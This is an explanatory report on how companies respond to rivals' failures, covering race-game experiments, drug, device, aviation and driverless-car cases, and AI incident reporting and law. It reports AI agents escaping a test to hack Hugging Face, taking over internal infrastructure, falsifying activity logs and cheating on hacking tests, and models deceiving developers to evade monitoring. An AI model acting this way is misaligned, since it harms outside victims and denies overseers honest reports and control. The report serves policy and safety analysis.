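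The researchers added the 10% group later, after the first players had not behaved as expected. The 8-point difference between this group and the 60% group is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1 to 15 points. The groups also differed in other ways. For example, 69% of the players in the 10% group were South African, compared with 23% in the 60% group. After adjustment for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk, the level of danger had no statistically significant effect. The experiment therefore provides only weak evidence that a higher risk of disaster made people slightly more careful.

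The rival's last move was a better predictor of a player's choice. The odds that a player would choose unsafe development were about 2.3 times as high after a rival's unsafe choice as after a safe one. A player who chose unsafe development half the time after a rival's safe choice would therefore choose it about 70% of the time after an unsafe one. Players who opened with an unsafe choice were also more likely to make one later, but that estimate is too imprecise to rule out no effect.

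The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players had chosen safe development, each step that a player was behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third. This result is barely statistically significant, and it is not significant if the analysis leaves out players' first moves. But after making an unsafe choice themselves, players were more likely to make another if they were ahead. Averaged over all situations, a player's position made little difference.

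Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns only after their planned comparisons had found nothing. The response to rivals is also weaker in their planned statistical model, which allows some pairs to be more reckless than others throughout the race. In that model, when players had just chosen safe development, a rival's unsafe choice raises their odds of choosing unsafe development by a factor of 1.3, compared with 1.8 in the other analysis, and the estimate narrowly misses statistical significance. Players were paired at random, so a pair's shared recklessness probably developed during the race. Players may have been responding more to the whole history of play than to the last round.

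A player who sees a rival make an unsafe choice in this game learns about the rival's speed but not about the danger, which both players know exactly. Setbacks happen only after the race is over. The experiment therefore supports the concern that people match a rival's haste, but it cannot show how they would respond to a rival's accident.

### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse* (August 2026), Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues had language models play the same game, each against a copy of itself. Over the first five rounds, OpenAI's GPT-5 nano chose unsafe development 17% of the time, compared with 22% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5, 54% for GPT-5.4 nano and 56% for people. Google's three Gemini models chose it most often, 73% to 83% of the time.

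The table shows how often five of the language models and the human players chose unsafe development at each level of danger. The human figures leave out the first round. The last row is a prediction from an evolutionary model, in which players tend to copy the strategies that earn the most.

| | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
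| GPT-5 nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |
| Evolutionary model | 99% | 98% | 2% |

The Gemini models responded to the danger much more than people did. Claude Opus 5 came closer to the theory, racing in almost every round at the lowest risk and hardly ever at the highest. People did not switch in this way. To fit the human data, Fernández Domingos and Han had to assume that players copy successful strategies only weakly and often change strategy at random.

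Pham and colleagues also ran races among three, four and five companies, using two of the models. GPT-5 nano chose unsafe development 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, respectively, and GPT-5.4 nano did so 84%, 87% and 84% of the time. Neither model's rate rose steadily with the number of companies. However, each combination of model, risk and group size had only ten races, and the payoffs changed with the number of companies, so the results do not isolate the effect of an extra rival.

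The models vary less in how they play than people do, which limits what experiments with them can show about people. Pham and colleagues sorted 760 records of play, from people and models together, into eleven typical patterns. People displayed all eleven, but 95% of GPT-5 nano's records fell into three, and all of Claude Opus 5's fell into two. Sixty runs of one model are therefore more like one person playing sixty times than like sixty people. A model can match the human average, as GPT-5.4 nano nearly does, without reproducing the mix of cautious and reckless players behind it. That mix could matter a great deal in a real industry if the outcome depends on the most reckless player's incentives, as it does in Polborn's model.

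The models' choices also depended on different factors from people's. The rival's previous move was the best predictor of play for people and for Claude Sonnet 5, but it hardly helped to predict GPT-5 nano's choices. When the instructions described a company's executive as a risk-taker instead of as very cautious, the models' share of unsafe choices rose by 50 to 98 percentage points. People's taste for risk, measured before the game, made no detectable difference to their play.

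It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested this with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that was not among the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but worked out how a round had changed the state of the race only 22% of the time.

### Do people leave the trials to others?

In *Bandits in the lab*, Hoelzemann and Klein (2021) tested whether people free-ride as models of strategic experimentation predict. Their 100 participants in Sydney played in groups of two or three. Each could switch at any moment between a safe option that gave 10 points a second and a risky one that had an even chance of being good. A good risky option gave 2,500 points about once every 100 seconds, and a bad one gave nothing. Games lasted two minutes on average.

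Everyone could see what the others in their group chose and earned. In some groups, the risky option was either good for all the members or bad for all of them. In the others, each member's option was independent, so members could learn nothing about their own option from the others' results. Comparing the two kinds of group shows how people behave when they can learn from each other.

The clearest test of free-riding comes when the chance that the risky option is good has fallen to between about 23% and 35%. In this range, a person alone should still try the option, but a person who can learn from partners may prefer to let them try it. Pairs who could learn from each other used the risky option 51% of the time, compared with 78% for independent pairs. The results for groups of three were almost identical.

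Partners often left the trials to one person at a time. For 63% of the time before the first success, exactly one member of a linked pair was using the risky option, compared with 20% in independent pairs. This resembles the equilibria in which firms take turns. Linked groups nevertheless earned more than independent ones, by about 20% in pairs and 45% in groups of three, although the difference for pairs was not significant at the 5% level.

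People did not free-ride as precisely as the theory predicts. When the risky option was the better choice whatever their partner did, linked pairs used it 68% of the time, compared with 90% for independent pairs. They also used it about half the time after the evidence had become so discouraging that, in theory, nobody should have. If developers behaved the same way, some would wait too long at first and others would persist too long with a failing product.

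The player with the least to lose seems to go first. *Strategic Experimentation in the Lab* (Boyce, Bruner and McKee, 2016) had two players choose twice whether to try a risky option, and one of them was known to give up less by trying it. According to an earlier version of the paper, *Be My Guinea Pig* (2009), when only one player tried the risky option in the first round, that player was the one the theory predicted at least 96% of the time. Players still undervalued information and tried the risky option less than they should have.

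Sharing the rewards can change this behavior. *How teams overcome free-riding in strategic experimentation* (Brütt, 2025) reports an experiment in which a success by either of two partners paid both. Partners tried more when they could see each other's efforts, although in theory they should try less, because seeing an effort fail discourages the other partner. Brütt attributes this to people leading by example and creating a norm of high effort. AI developers do not share their profits, so they have less reason to encourage each other. But the players in the AI race also tended to do what they saw their rival do, which made them less safe.

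### When the public news is bad

In the experiments on strategic experimentation, players wait for news of a success. No laboratory experiment appears to have tested Keller and Rady's version, in which the news is a breakdown. The closest experiments are on bank runs, in which depositors withdraw their money because they expect others to, and the bank cannot pay everyone at once.

*Understanding Bank-Run Contagion* (Brown, Trautmann and Vlahu, 2017) reports an experiment in which players decided whether to withdraw their money from a bank. Some players first saw whether depositors at another bank had withdrawn theirs. Withdrawals at the other bank made these players expect a run on their own bank, but only if they knew that the two banks were economically linked. People who pay attention to correlated risk should respond this way.

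Chakravarty, Fonseca and Kaplan (2014) found a different result in *An experiment on the causes of bank run contagions*. Players reacted to withdrawals at another bank even when the two banks' finances were independent. More withdrawals there could start a panic, but fewer did not calm players. Bayes' rule does not justify panicking over an unrelated bank or failing to be reassured by good news.

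If developers reacted as these depositors did, one developer's accident could make a rival more cautious even if their systems were built quite differently. But developers would probably pause less readily than the experiments suggest, because a developer that pauses may lose customers to its competitors, whereas a depositor who withdraws early avoids being last in line.

### Role-played races

Players in a longer and more realistic game seldom chose caution when they were about to deploy advanced AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a role-playing exercise, held between September 2020 and July 2024. Teams represented the American and Chinese governments and two technology companies. In almost every session, when a team was about to deploy the most advanced AI in the game,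 the facilitator explicitly offered it the choice to delay. Imminent safety concerns never led a team to do so, even though many players knew about AI risks and the company teams had often urged governments to take safety seriously. In the few sessions where teams agreed to slow down, at least one team usually broke the agreement.

This is weaker evidence than a controlled experiment because it rests on the recollections of three facilitators, who also designed the game and helped write the paper. They completed standard written records for only 17 of the 43 sessions. Teams often reached the most advanced AI on the final turn, so a team that waited would have had no later turn to deploy it. The facilitators' list of recurring patterns does not include a company's response to a rival's accident, and the last session took place two years before the disclosures of July 2026.

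### An experiment with a rival's accident

No published experiment appears to have tested whether players slow down after seeing a rival's accident during a race. Researchers could adapt Fernández Domingos and Han's game to test this, but accidents would have to happen during the race, and players would have to be unsure how dangerous their own systems were.

Suppose each company has a 20% chance of having a flawed system, and only flawed systems have accidents. The researcher tells half of the pairs that their systems share a component, which makes the correlation between their risks 0.5, and tells the others that their systems are unrelated. When one company has an accident, the researcher decides at random whether the other learns of it immediately or only after the race. In linked pairs, the news should raise a player's estimate of the chance that its own system is flawed to 60%, as in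 the earlier example of two developers, or to somewhat less if the player has had rounds without an accident. In unrelated pairs, the news should not change the estimate.

The researcher could also vary how the accident affects the race. In half of the pairs, the company that had the accident would lose two rounds of progress, and in the other half it would pay a fine and carry on. Players who had not heard about the accident would see only that their rival had stalled. Comparing them with players who knew the reason would separate the effect of the news from the temptation to overtake.

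The game could let players pay to test their system, pay to repair it, sit out a round or postpone a release, instead of offering only a choice between safe and unsafe development. Researchers could then measure each response separately. In Fernández Domingos and Han's data, the share of unsafe choices had a standard deviation of about 24 percentage points across players. With that much variation, each condition would need about 90 players whose rival had an accident to give an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point change.

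Players should also estimate their own risk before and after the accident, as Brütt's participants did for the quality of their projects. Some players might carry on because they thought the accident had nothing to do with their own system, and others because they accepted the danger and still wanted to win.

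## Responses to rivals' failures in other industries

Drug companies, medical-device makers and airlines fail often and publicly enough for researchers to study how their competitors responded. These records are less conclusive than a controlled experiment, but they cover companies that had money at stake and were unsure about their own products.

In the spring of 2018, the drug company Incyte announced that epacadostat, a cancer drug that blocks an enzyme called IDO, had failed. NewLink Genetics then stopped a melanoma trial of its own IDO drug and cited Incyte's result. Bristol-Myers Squibb ended three trials of another IDO drug. Krieger measured how common such reactions are.

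### When the rival used the same technology

Krieger followed 10,639 phase II projects between 1997 and 2014, each testing one drug against one disease. Phase II is usually the first serious test of whether a drug works. He counted two drugs as the same technology if they acted on the same biological target in the same way. He compared companies that had learned of a competitor's failure within the previous two quarters with companies that had not, matching projects by age and disease.

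Companies stopped 1.2% of projects in an average quarter, or about 2.4% over six months. The table applies Krieger's estimates to that rate.

| Competitor's failed project | Change in the rate of stopping | Projects stopped in six months, per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Same disease, same technology | +109% | 5.0 |
| Different disease, same technology | +17% | 2.8 |
| Same disease, different technology | −5% (not statistically significant) | 2.3 |

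The theory of correlated risk predicts this pattern. A drug that fails against one disease may still work against another, where patients might tolerate different side effects, so the failure is weaker evidence about projects for other diseases. The first row is the most informative because the failure also removed a competitor, which gave companies a reason to continue. They stopped more often anyway, so on average the bad news about the technology outweighed the commercial opportunity.

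Companies may also have reacted more to the closest failures because those were easier to notice. Krieger raises this possibility because failures in other diseases took longer to affect decisions.

The reaction was still modest. Even after the most relevant kind of failure, companies kept about 95 of 100 projects going for at least another six months. Companies stopped 2,550 projects in total, and Krieger estimates that they would have stopped 129 fewer if they had learned nothing from each other. He cannot tell whether the extra decisions to stop were wise.

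Two similar drugs might fail independently at about the same time, which would look as if one company had learned from the other's failure. To check this, Krieger examined projects that were too young to have finished their first phase II trial, and separately left out projects close to the end of a trial. Both checks gave similar results. Companies also did not stop more projects in the nine months before a competitor's failure became public.

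Companies with more evidence of their own reacted less to rivals' failures. Krieger found no detectable response to phase II failures among 3,195 projects that had already reached phase III, the last stage of testing. Similarly, in the model of Choi and colleagues, a follower ignores its rival's failure if it trusts its own tests.

Companies' responses also depended on how many others were using the technology. After a failure in a different disease, companies with few such competitors stopped projects 85% more often than usual, while companies with many stopped them only 7% more often. Krieger suggests that companies with many competitors were waiting for further results. After a failure in the same disease, the number of competitors made no significant difference. There are only a few leading AI developers, so each has few other results to wait for, and a single disclosure would therefore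 influence them more.

### What a rival's absence is worth

A competitor's failure can also encourage a company to continue. When few drug companies were working on a disease, they became less likely to stop a project after a competitor using a different technology failed. They learned little about their own drug from the failure, but it improved their chance of having the market almost to themselves.

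This effect seems to dominate among medical device makers. In *Recalls, Innovation, and Competitor Response*, Ball, Macher and Stern (2019) used US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) records from 2003 to 2015. They measured how the time companies took to submit their next new product for approval varied with the number of recalls their competitors had issued in the previous two years. They adjusted for the year and for lasting differences between companies and between product types, so the analysis mainly compares times when competitors had many recalls with times when they had few.

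Companies averaged 160 days between submissions for products similar to ones already on the market. An increase of one standard deviation in competitors' recalls shortened the interval by 42 days, while an increase of one standard deviation in a company's own recalls lengthened it by 75 days. Competitors reacted most in markets with few companies, where each had the most to gain.

After patients died, the heart-device maker Guidant recalled several of its best-selling implantable defibrillators in 2005. It did not submit another new defibrillator for regulatory approval for six years, but its main competitors, Medtronic and St. Jude Medical, each submitted new models soon after the recall.

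The evidence is weaker for riskier and more original devices, because the data include only 191 submissions. Competitors' recalls in the same medical specialty were associated with submissions about 258 days earlier, compared with an average gap of 641 days, but the estimate for all competitors' recalls combined was not statistically significant. The working paper also reports a 12.6-day delay in minor products after competitors recalled the same type of product, which conflicts with its conclusions.

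A revised version, *Product Recalls and New Product Development*, reports a smaller effect. Only publicly traded companies and those with a broad range of products sped up, by just over two weeks for each standard deviation. Smaller or privately owned companies may have lacked the staff or the financial incentive to take advantage of a competitor's trouble.

Device makers probably respond differently from drug companies because a recall usually exposes one manufacturer's mistake, while a failed drug trial casts doubt on an idea that several companies share. Guidant's recall, for example, did not lead people to conclude that defibrillators do not work. The correlation between the device makers' risks was therefore low. The market that a failed rival left behind was also valuable, since gross margins on medical devices often exceed 80%.

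The two studies also measure different responses. Krieger counts abandoned projects, and Ball and colleagues measure when companies submitted new products. Neither study can show whether a company checked its existing products for the fault behind its competitor's failure. The revised study by Ball and colleagues found no link between the timing of submissions after a recall and the quality of later products, so hurrying did not noticeably harm quality.

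An AI failure could resemble either case. If a widely used training method taught models to deceive their testers, every developer that used the method would have reason to doubt its own models, as makers of IDO drugs did. An internet connection left open by mistake is more like a manufacturing defect, because rivals can check for it quickly and continue if they find nothing.

### Severe failures and near misses

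Companies can also respond to failure by making their products safer. Rocket launches provide a long record of this, and their successes and failures are easy to tell apart. Madsen and Desai (2010) found in *Failing to Learn?* that launch organizations learned more from failures than from successes, and that the size of a failure affected how much they learned. According to strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure*, the study covered more than 4,600 launches from 1957 to 2004, including 426 failures. Organizations that had experienced failures were less likely to fail later than those that had not.

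The organizations also remembered failures for longer than successes. The researchers estimated that after one year, organizations kept 89% of what they had learned from a failure, but only 34% of what they had learned from a success. At those rates, about 70% of the lesson from a failure would remain after three years, compared with 4% for a success. These estimates come from a statistical model of later launches, because nobody can observe an organization's knowledge directly.

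Such estimates should be read with caution. According to Krieger's summary, *The Empirics of Learning from Failure* (Bennett and Snyder, 2017) shows that estimates of learning are biased when they rely on running totals of past successes and failures. An organization that loses several early rockets through bad luck and then returns to its normal record can appear to have learned. The launch results also concern organizations' own failures, which are more painful and easier to investigate than a competitor's.

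Severe failures attract much more attention than near misses. When a piece of foam insulation fell off the space shuttle Atlantis during a launch in 2002, NASA investigated only briefly because the mission succeeded. The next year, the same problem destroyed Columbia and killed its crew of seven. This time, investigators went through 30,000 documents, conducted more than 200 interviews and recommended 29 changes.

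Between 1990 and 2007, American airlines improved their safety after their own accidents and after accidents at other airlines, but they learned from near misses only when the danger was obvious. If AI developers behave similarly, they will pay attention when a rival's model breaks into another company's systems, as OpenAI's did in July 2026. They may ignore a report of a failed attempt, even though it could reveal the same hazard.

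A company's view of its own record may also affect how it responds to a rival's failure. Dahlin and Baum (2007), in *Aspiration performance and railroads' patterns of learning from train wrecks and crashes*, studied the accident costs of large American freight railroads from 1975 to 2001. When a railroad's accident rate differed from the level it aspired to, it learned less from its own accidents and more from those of other railroads. A developer whose safety record is close to the level it aspired to might therefore take less interest in a rival's failure.

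Companies may check their products for the fault behind a rival's failure and still have a similar failure years later. After an electrical fault caused a Delta rocket to fail in 1986, the American launch industry inspected the wiring of its boosters. More than 12 years later, according to The Space Review, a chafed wire briefly cut power to the guidance system of a Titan rocket, which then broke up in flight. The Titan came from a different manufacturer than the Delta, and a different government agency launched it.

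### How accident investigations spread the lesson

How much rivals can learn from a failure depends on how well someone explains it. In American aviation, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, investigates accidents and publishes its findings. It recommends changes to airlines, manufacturers and regulators but cannot order anyone to adopt them. American law bars the use of the board's conclusions as evidence in lawsuits for damages, which separates its search for causes from the question of who should pay.

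Haunschild and Sullivan (2002), in *Learning from Complexity*, used the board's records of 1,346 accidents and incidents at 310 American airlines between 1983 and 1997. They sorted the causes into 23 categories and measured how varied they were. Airlines whose accidents had more varied causes improved more. A one-standard-deviation increase in the variety of causes within accidents was associated with about 0.9 fewer accidents and incidents per 100,000 departures, compared with an average of about 4.

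One airline executive told the researchers about two accidents that an airline had within a year. The first happened because a pilot took off without removing ice from the plane, and the second because mechanics had forgotten to replace covers on the engines. Because the accidents looked so different, the airline searched for a common cause instead of just blaming the pilot for one and the mechanics for the other. It found that it had been putting too much pressure on staff to depart on time.

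An airline that read only that a rival's pilot had forgotten to de-ice a plane would check its own de-icing. If it also read that the pilot had been under pressure to depart on time, it could look for similar pressure in its own company. An AI developer can likewise learn more from a rival's explanation of why staff left a connection open than from the news that they did.

The benefit of varied causes applied mainly to airlines with simple fleets. Airlines that flew many types of plane seemed to learn more from the industry's experience and from general improvements in technology. However, Haunschild and Sullivan measured industry experience by the total distance airlines had flown, so this result does not isolate the effect of competitors' accidents.

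Dahlin and Baum, in *My Accident or Yours?*, distinguish four ways railroads can learn from accidents. A railroad can analyze its own accidents, copy what other railroads did after theirs, adopt the recommendations of outside investigators, or follow new regulations based on patterns across the industry. The last two are possible even if the railroad that had the accident is unwilling to explain it.

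Companies do not always act on a good explanation of a rival's failure. In 1995, British Airways recommended changes to the water deflector on Concorde's landing gear. After Air France's Concorde crash in 2000, investigators found that Air France had never made those changes. In drug development, extra publicity about a failure seems unnecessary. According to Krieger, companies reacted about as strongly to competitors' failures announced without a press release as to those announced with one. The companies already knew from trial registers which drug and disease each competitor was testing.

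### After Uber's fatal crash

The first crash in which a self-driving car killed a pedestrian was a test of how direct competitors react to a death. On March 18, 2018, an Uber test car with a safety driver at the wheel struck Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. Uber stopped testing on public roads in every city where it operated, and Arizona's governor then suspended its permission to test in the state. Uber resumed testing in December, nine months after the crash, with a small trial in Pittsburgh at lower speeds and with two employees in each car.

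Three other companies stopped testing, each for a different reason. Toyota paused its fully automated tests on US public roads because it feared the crash would upset its test drivers. The startup nuTonomy stopped in Boston at the city's request and resumed within weeks. Nvidia, which supplied Uber with chips but not self-driving software, suspended its own road tests. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said good engineers should wait to see what they could learn from the accident. Of the three, only Nvidia clearly stopped in order to learn about its own risk.

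Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, and Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, both kept testing. Within a week of the crash, Waymo's chief executive, John Krafcik, said he was confident its technology could have handled the situation. Days later, Waymo announced it would buy up to 20,000 Jaguar cars for its taxi service, and in December it began charging passengers around Phoenix. Waymo must have been negotiating with Jaguar before the crash, so the announcement is not evidence that Waymo sped up.

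Krafcik was in effect arguing that the two companies' risks were only weakly correlated. The NTSB's investigation later supported part of his argument. Uber's car had detected Herzberg more than five seconds before impact but never identified her as a pedestrian. Uber had switched off the car's built-in emergency braking during automated driving, and its safety driver had been watching a video on a phone. The board also criticized Uber's safety culture. Some of these failings were specific to Uber, but any company that relied on one person to watch an automated car had reason to worry about distraction.

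Competitors had to decide how to respond before they knew most of this. The board published its preliminary findings two months after the crash and its full conclusions after 20 months. By then, Uber's cars had been back on the road for almost a year.

### After Cruise's withdrawal

The second crash involved Cruise, which was already carrying passengers. On October 2, 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24 and accused the company of misrepresenting the safety of its technology. Two days later, Cruise stopped driverless operations across the United States. It later resumed some driving with people at the wheel, but General Motors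 stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024.

Waymo, Cruise's main competitor, kept operating and expanded. In 2024, it opened its service to everyone in San Francisco, where Cruise, its only driverless competitor, had stopped operating, and then in Los Angeles. It reported more than 100,000 paid trips a week in August 2024 and more than 250,000 in April 2025.

In May 2023, five months before Cruise's crash, Waymo was providing about 10,000 trips a week and said it aimed to provide ten times as many by the following summer. It reached that number roughly on schedule. Judged by this plan, the crash neither slowed Waymo's expansion nor visibly sped it up in the first year.

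Other companies also went ahead, though more slowly. Amazon's Zoox kept testing and began offering free rides to the public in Las Vegas in September 2025 and in San Francisco two months later. Tesla started a small taxi service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025 with an employee in each car, and began removing the employees from some cars in January 2026. Motional postponed its driverless service in 2024, but one of its two owners had already decided to stop funding it, so Cruise's crash was probably not the main reason.

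These companies did pause service or fix their software after their own accidents. Waymo updated its software and issued a recall after two of its cars hit the same towed pickup truck in December 2023. Zoox paused its driverless cars after a crash in Las Vegas in April 2025 and recalled their software. They may also have checked their cars for Cruise's flaw, but a company can test how its cars pull over after a collision without outsiders noticing. Public records therefore contain much more information about the companies' expansion than about any such checks.

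Cruise also made it harder for others to learn from the crash. Regulators complained that the company had not promptly told them about the dragging, and in 2024 it admitted submitting a false report to federal investigators. The most obvious lesson for other companies may have been that hiding an accident could cost them their permits. That would encourage them to be open with regulators but would not make their cars safer.

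### How AI development differs

Public authorities investigated both driverless-car cases, but competitors of OpenAI and Anthropic first had to rely on the companies' own accounts of the July 2026 incidents. A developer may describe a flaw accurately but leave out the commercial pressure or poor supervision behind it, and the lessons from those causes often apply most widely. Rivals could also discount a report whose author has a reputation to protect.

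Licensing affects how much rivals can gain from a failure. California could take Cruise's cars off the road and leave Waymo's on it, and the FDA decides whether a device maker may sell its next product. American law requires no formal license to release a general-purpose AI model. An AI developer that fails may therefore be able to return as soon as it chooses, which gives rivals less time to take its customers than Waymo had. But rivals also have one less reason to be careful, because they have no license to lose.

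Products also change faster in AI. The median phase II drug trial takes two and a half years, so a company that hears of a competitor's failure usually has time to reconsider. AI developers often release several models in a year. They would have replaced the model involved in a failure before an investigation as thorough as the one into Uber's crash had finished, and they could argue that the findings no longer applied. Flaws in training methods or company procedures could still carry over from one model to the next.

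Harm is also easier to recognize in the other industries than in AI. A drug trial has a measurable result, and a car crash has a victim. When an AI model leaves its test environment but damages nothing, developers can disagree about whether it was a serious warning or a minor testing mistake. The airlines' record suggests that many developers would learn little from such an event.

However, a crash by one company's taxi cannot injure the passengers in another's. AI developers that fear a disaster affecting all of them, like the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's models, have a reason for restraint that Waymo and Medtronic lacked when their competitors failed.

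## How AI incidents become known

AI has no equivalent of the NTSB, the agency that investigates American aviation accidents, so a developer hears about a rival's failure only if someone else notices and reports it. The source determines how soon competitors find out and how much they can do with the information.

### Victims and developers

The victim was the first to report the July 2026 hack. On July 16, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. KQED reports that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself, days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own tests. OpenAI disclosed the connection on July 21. Other developers knew from the first announcement that an AI agent could carry out such an attack, which was a reason to check their defenses against intruders. They had a reason to check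 their own tests only when they learned, five days later, that the agent had escaped from a competitor's test.

A developer can explain more than a victim can, but it chooses what to publish and when. OpenAI released its first findings quickly "to help defenders understand what happened", according to a statement quoted by Common Dreams. In August, its staff told a security conference that the agents had collaborated through message boards, according to Fortune (2026). Transformer's *A secret AI framework won't work* adds that several weeks before the hack, OpenAI had discovered agents taking over some of its internal infrastructure and had kept training and testing the models. The San Francisco news site Mission Local reports that OpenAI first noticed irregular activity in May. Competitors therefore heard about some of the warning signs two to three months after OpenAI saw them.

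Developers also describe failures in the documents they publish with new models, often called system cards. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments no later than when they deploy a model. A failure during training may therefore stay unknown until release. If the developer never releases the model, as OpenAI planned for its research prototype, the law requires no such document. Large developers must regularly send the state summaries of the risks from internal use, but these are confidential.

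Journalists have uncovered incidents that developers had not announced. In September 2026, according to Mission Local, Reuters linked OpenAI to agents that had hijacked a German website in May. Four advocacy groups sued five developers in November, and their filing, Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), cites press reports of several more incidents. In one, an AI agent gained access to an Australian government health database, and in another, an agent sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. Competitors can learn from such reports what behavior to look for, but seldom its technical cause.

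### Outside evaluators

Organizations that test models from several companies can tell developers whether they share a problem, which no developer could learn from its own tests alone. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, reported that every leading model it had tested tried to cheat on tests of hacking ability, according to Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls*. A developer that reads this has good reason to suspect its own model of doing the same, even if the institute did not test it. In the terms used earlier, the finding raises the developer's estimate of the correlation between its own risk and its rivals'.

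However, evaluators depend on the companies for access. OpenAI let two research organizations, METR and Redwood Research, investigate the July hack, and they published a report in late August. Mission Local reports that OpenAI limited them to events between June 26 and July 13. It also reports that they agreed not to examine how serious OpenAI's security failures were, how well its safeguards worked, or how effectively it had investigated and repaired the problem, which are questions an accident investigator would normally start with.

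Evaluators gained more access in the autumn. On October 15, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR employees access similar to its own staff's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. In mid-November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

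A delayed report can harm competitors as much as a redacted one, because they could deploy a model with the same flaw before the report came out. METR now works inside both companies and could recognize a flaw they share, but it could warn one about the other's problem only if its agreements allowed it to pass on what it had learned.

### What staff may tell evaluators

An evaluator with broad access still needs employees to point out where the problems are. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, raised doubts about how freely employees can do so. The company announced the dismissals on October 9, according to the Associated Press in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI called their conduct a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive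 information.

The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He said talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

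The two accounts are partly compatible. A company can want its staff to talk to an evaluator and still punish them for sharing material that its rules protect. But employees who do not know what they may share will probably say less than the rules allow. The agreements OpenAI announced five weeks later give evaluators official access, so they may depend less on informal conversations.

California's SB 53 protects employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents when they report a serious danger to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or certain people within the company. The law does not list outside evaluators, journalists or other developers as recipients. It also does not protect evaluators from retaliation if they report a danger themselves, according to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*.

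### Auditors under the White House accord

Auditors may eventually become another source. In September 2026, AI companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for all AI). Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so some auditors may start work before they know which standards to apply. California has adopted SB 813, which creates a framework for independent assessments of AI risks, according to the Manteca Bulletin's *Newsom signs McNerney’s bill to assess potential AI safety risks*.

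An audit can make the audited company safer without its competitors learning anything. Competitors would benefit if auditors published their findings, or if an auditor with several clients found a flaw at one and then looked for it at the others.

### What developers must report

The main reporting laws differ in their deadlines, but all of them send reports to governments, not to competitors.

| Law | What developers must report | Deadline | Recipient | What competitors see |
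|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | "critical safety incidents" | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority in the 24-hour cases | at most an anonymized annual summary, starting in January 2027 |
| New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027 | the same category of incidents | 72 hours after determining that one occurred | state Department of Financial Services | at most an annual report |
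| EU AI Act, with its code of practice | "serious incidents" | 2 to 15 days after becoming aware, depending on the harm | the European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | no individual reports |

California's law did not require OpenAI to report the July hack because it "did not meet the threshold", Jonathan Snow of the state's Office of Emergency Services told legislators on August 10, according to Mission Local. Of the law's four kinds of critical safety incident, three require actual harm, such as death or bodily injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it and must show a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The law defines catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

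Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, consider whether the hack fits this fourth category. They think the models arguably deceived OpenAI, and that the test was not designed to provoke an attack on a real company. The requirement of a higher catastrophic risk is the hardest to meet, because the hack injured nobody and did limited financial damage. METR's later report found that agents had falsified parts of their activity logs, which strengthens the case for deception but does not settle whether the hack meets the catastrophic risk requirement. New York and Illinois define critical safety incidents in the same way, so their laws have the same gap.

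Even if OpenAI had filed a report, its competitors would not have seen it. SB 53 requires only the date, a short description, the reason the incident qualifies, and whether it involved internal use. The reports are exempt from public records requests. California may share them with legislators, the governor, other state agencies and the federal government, but even then trade secrets may be removed (CalMatters, 2025). The first annual summary is due on January 1, 2027, according to the California Office of Emergency Services' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. The summary must combine the incidents and conceal the companies' names. There are only a few developers and perhaps no qualifying incidents, so competitors may learn very little from it.

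The deadlines also start only when a developer discovers an incident, so a developer that never looks for incidents has nothing to report. For Anthropic's three incidents, no deadline could have started before the company searched its records. Failing to report a known incident can cost a large developer up to $1 million, a small sum for companies of this size.

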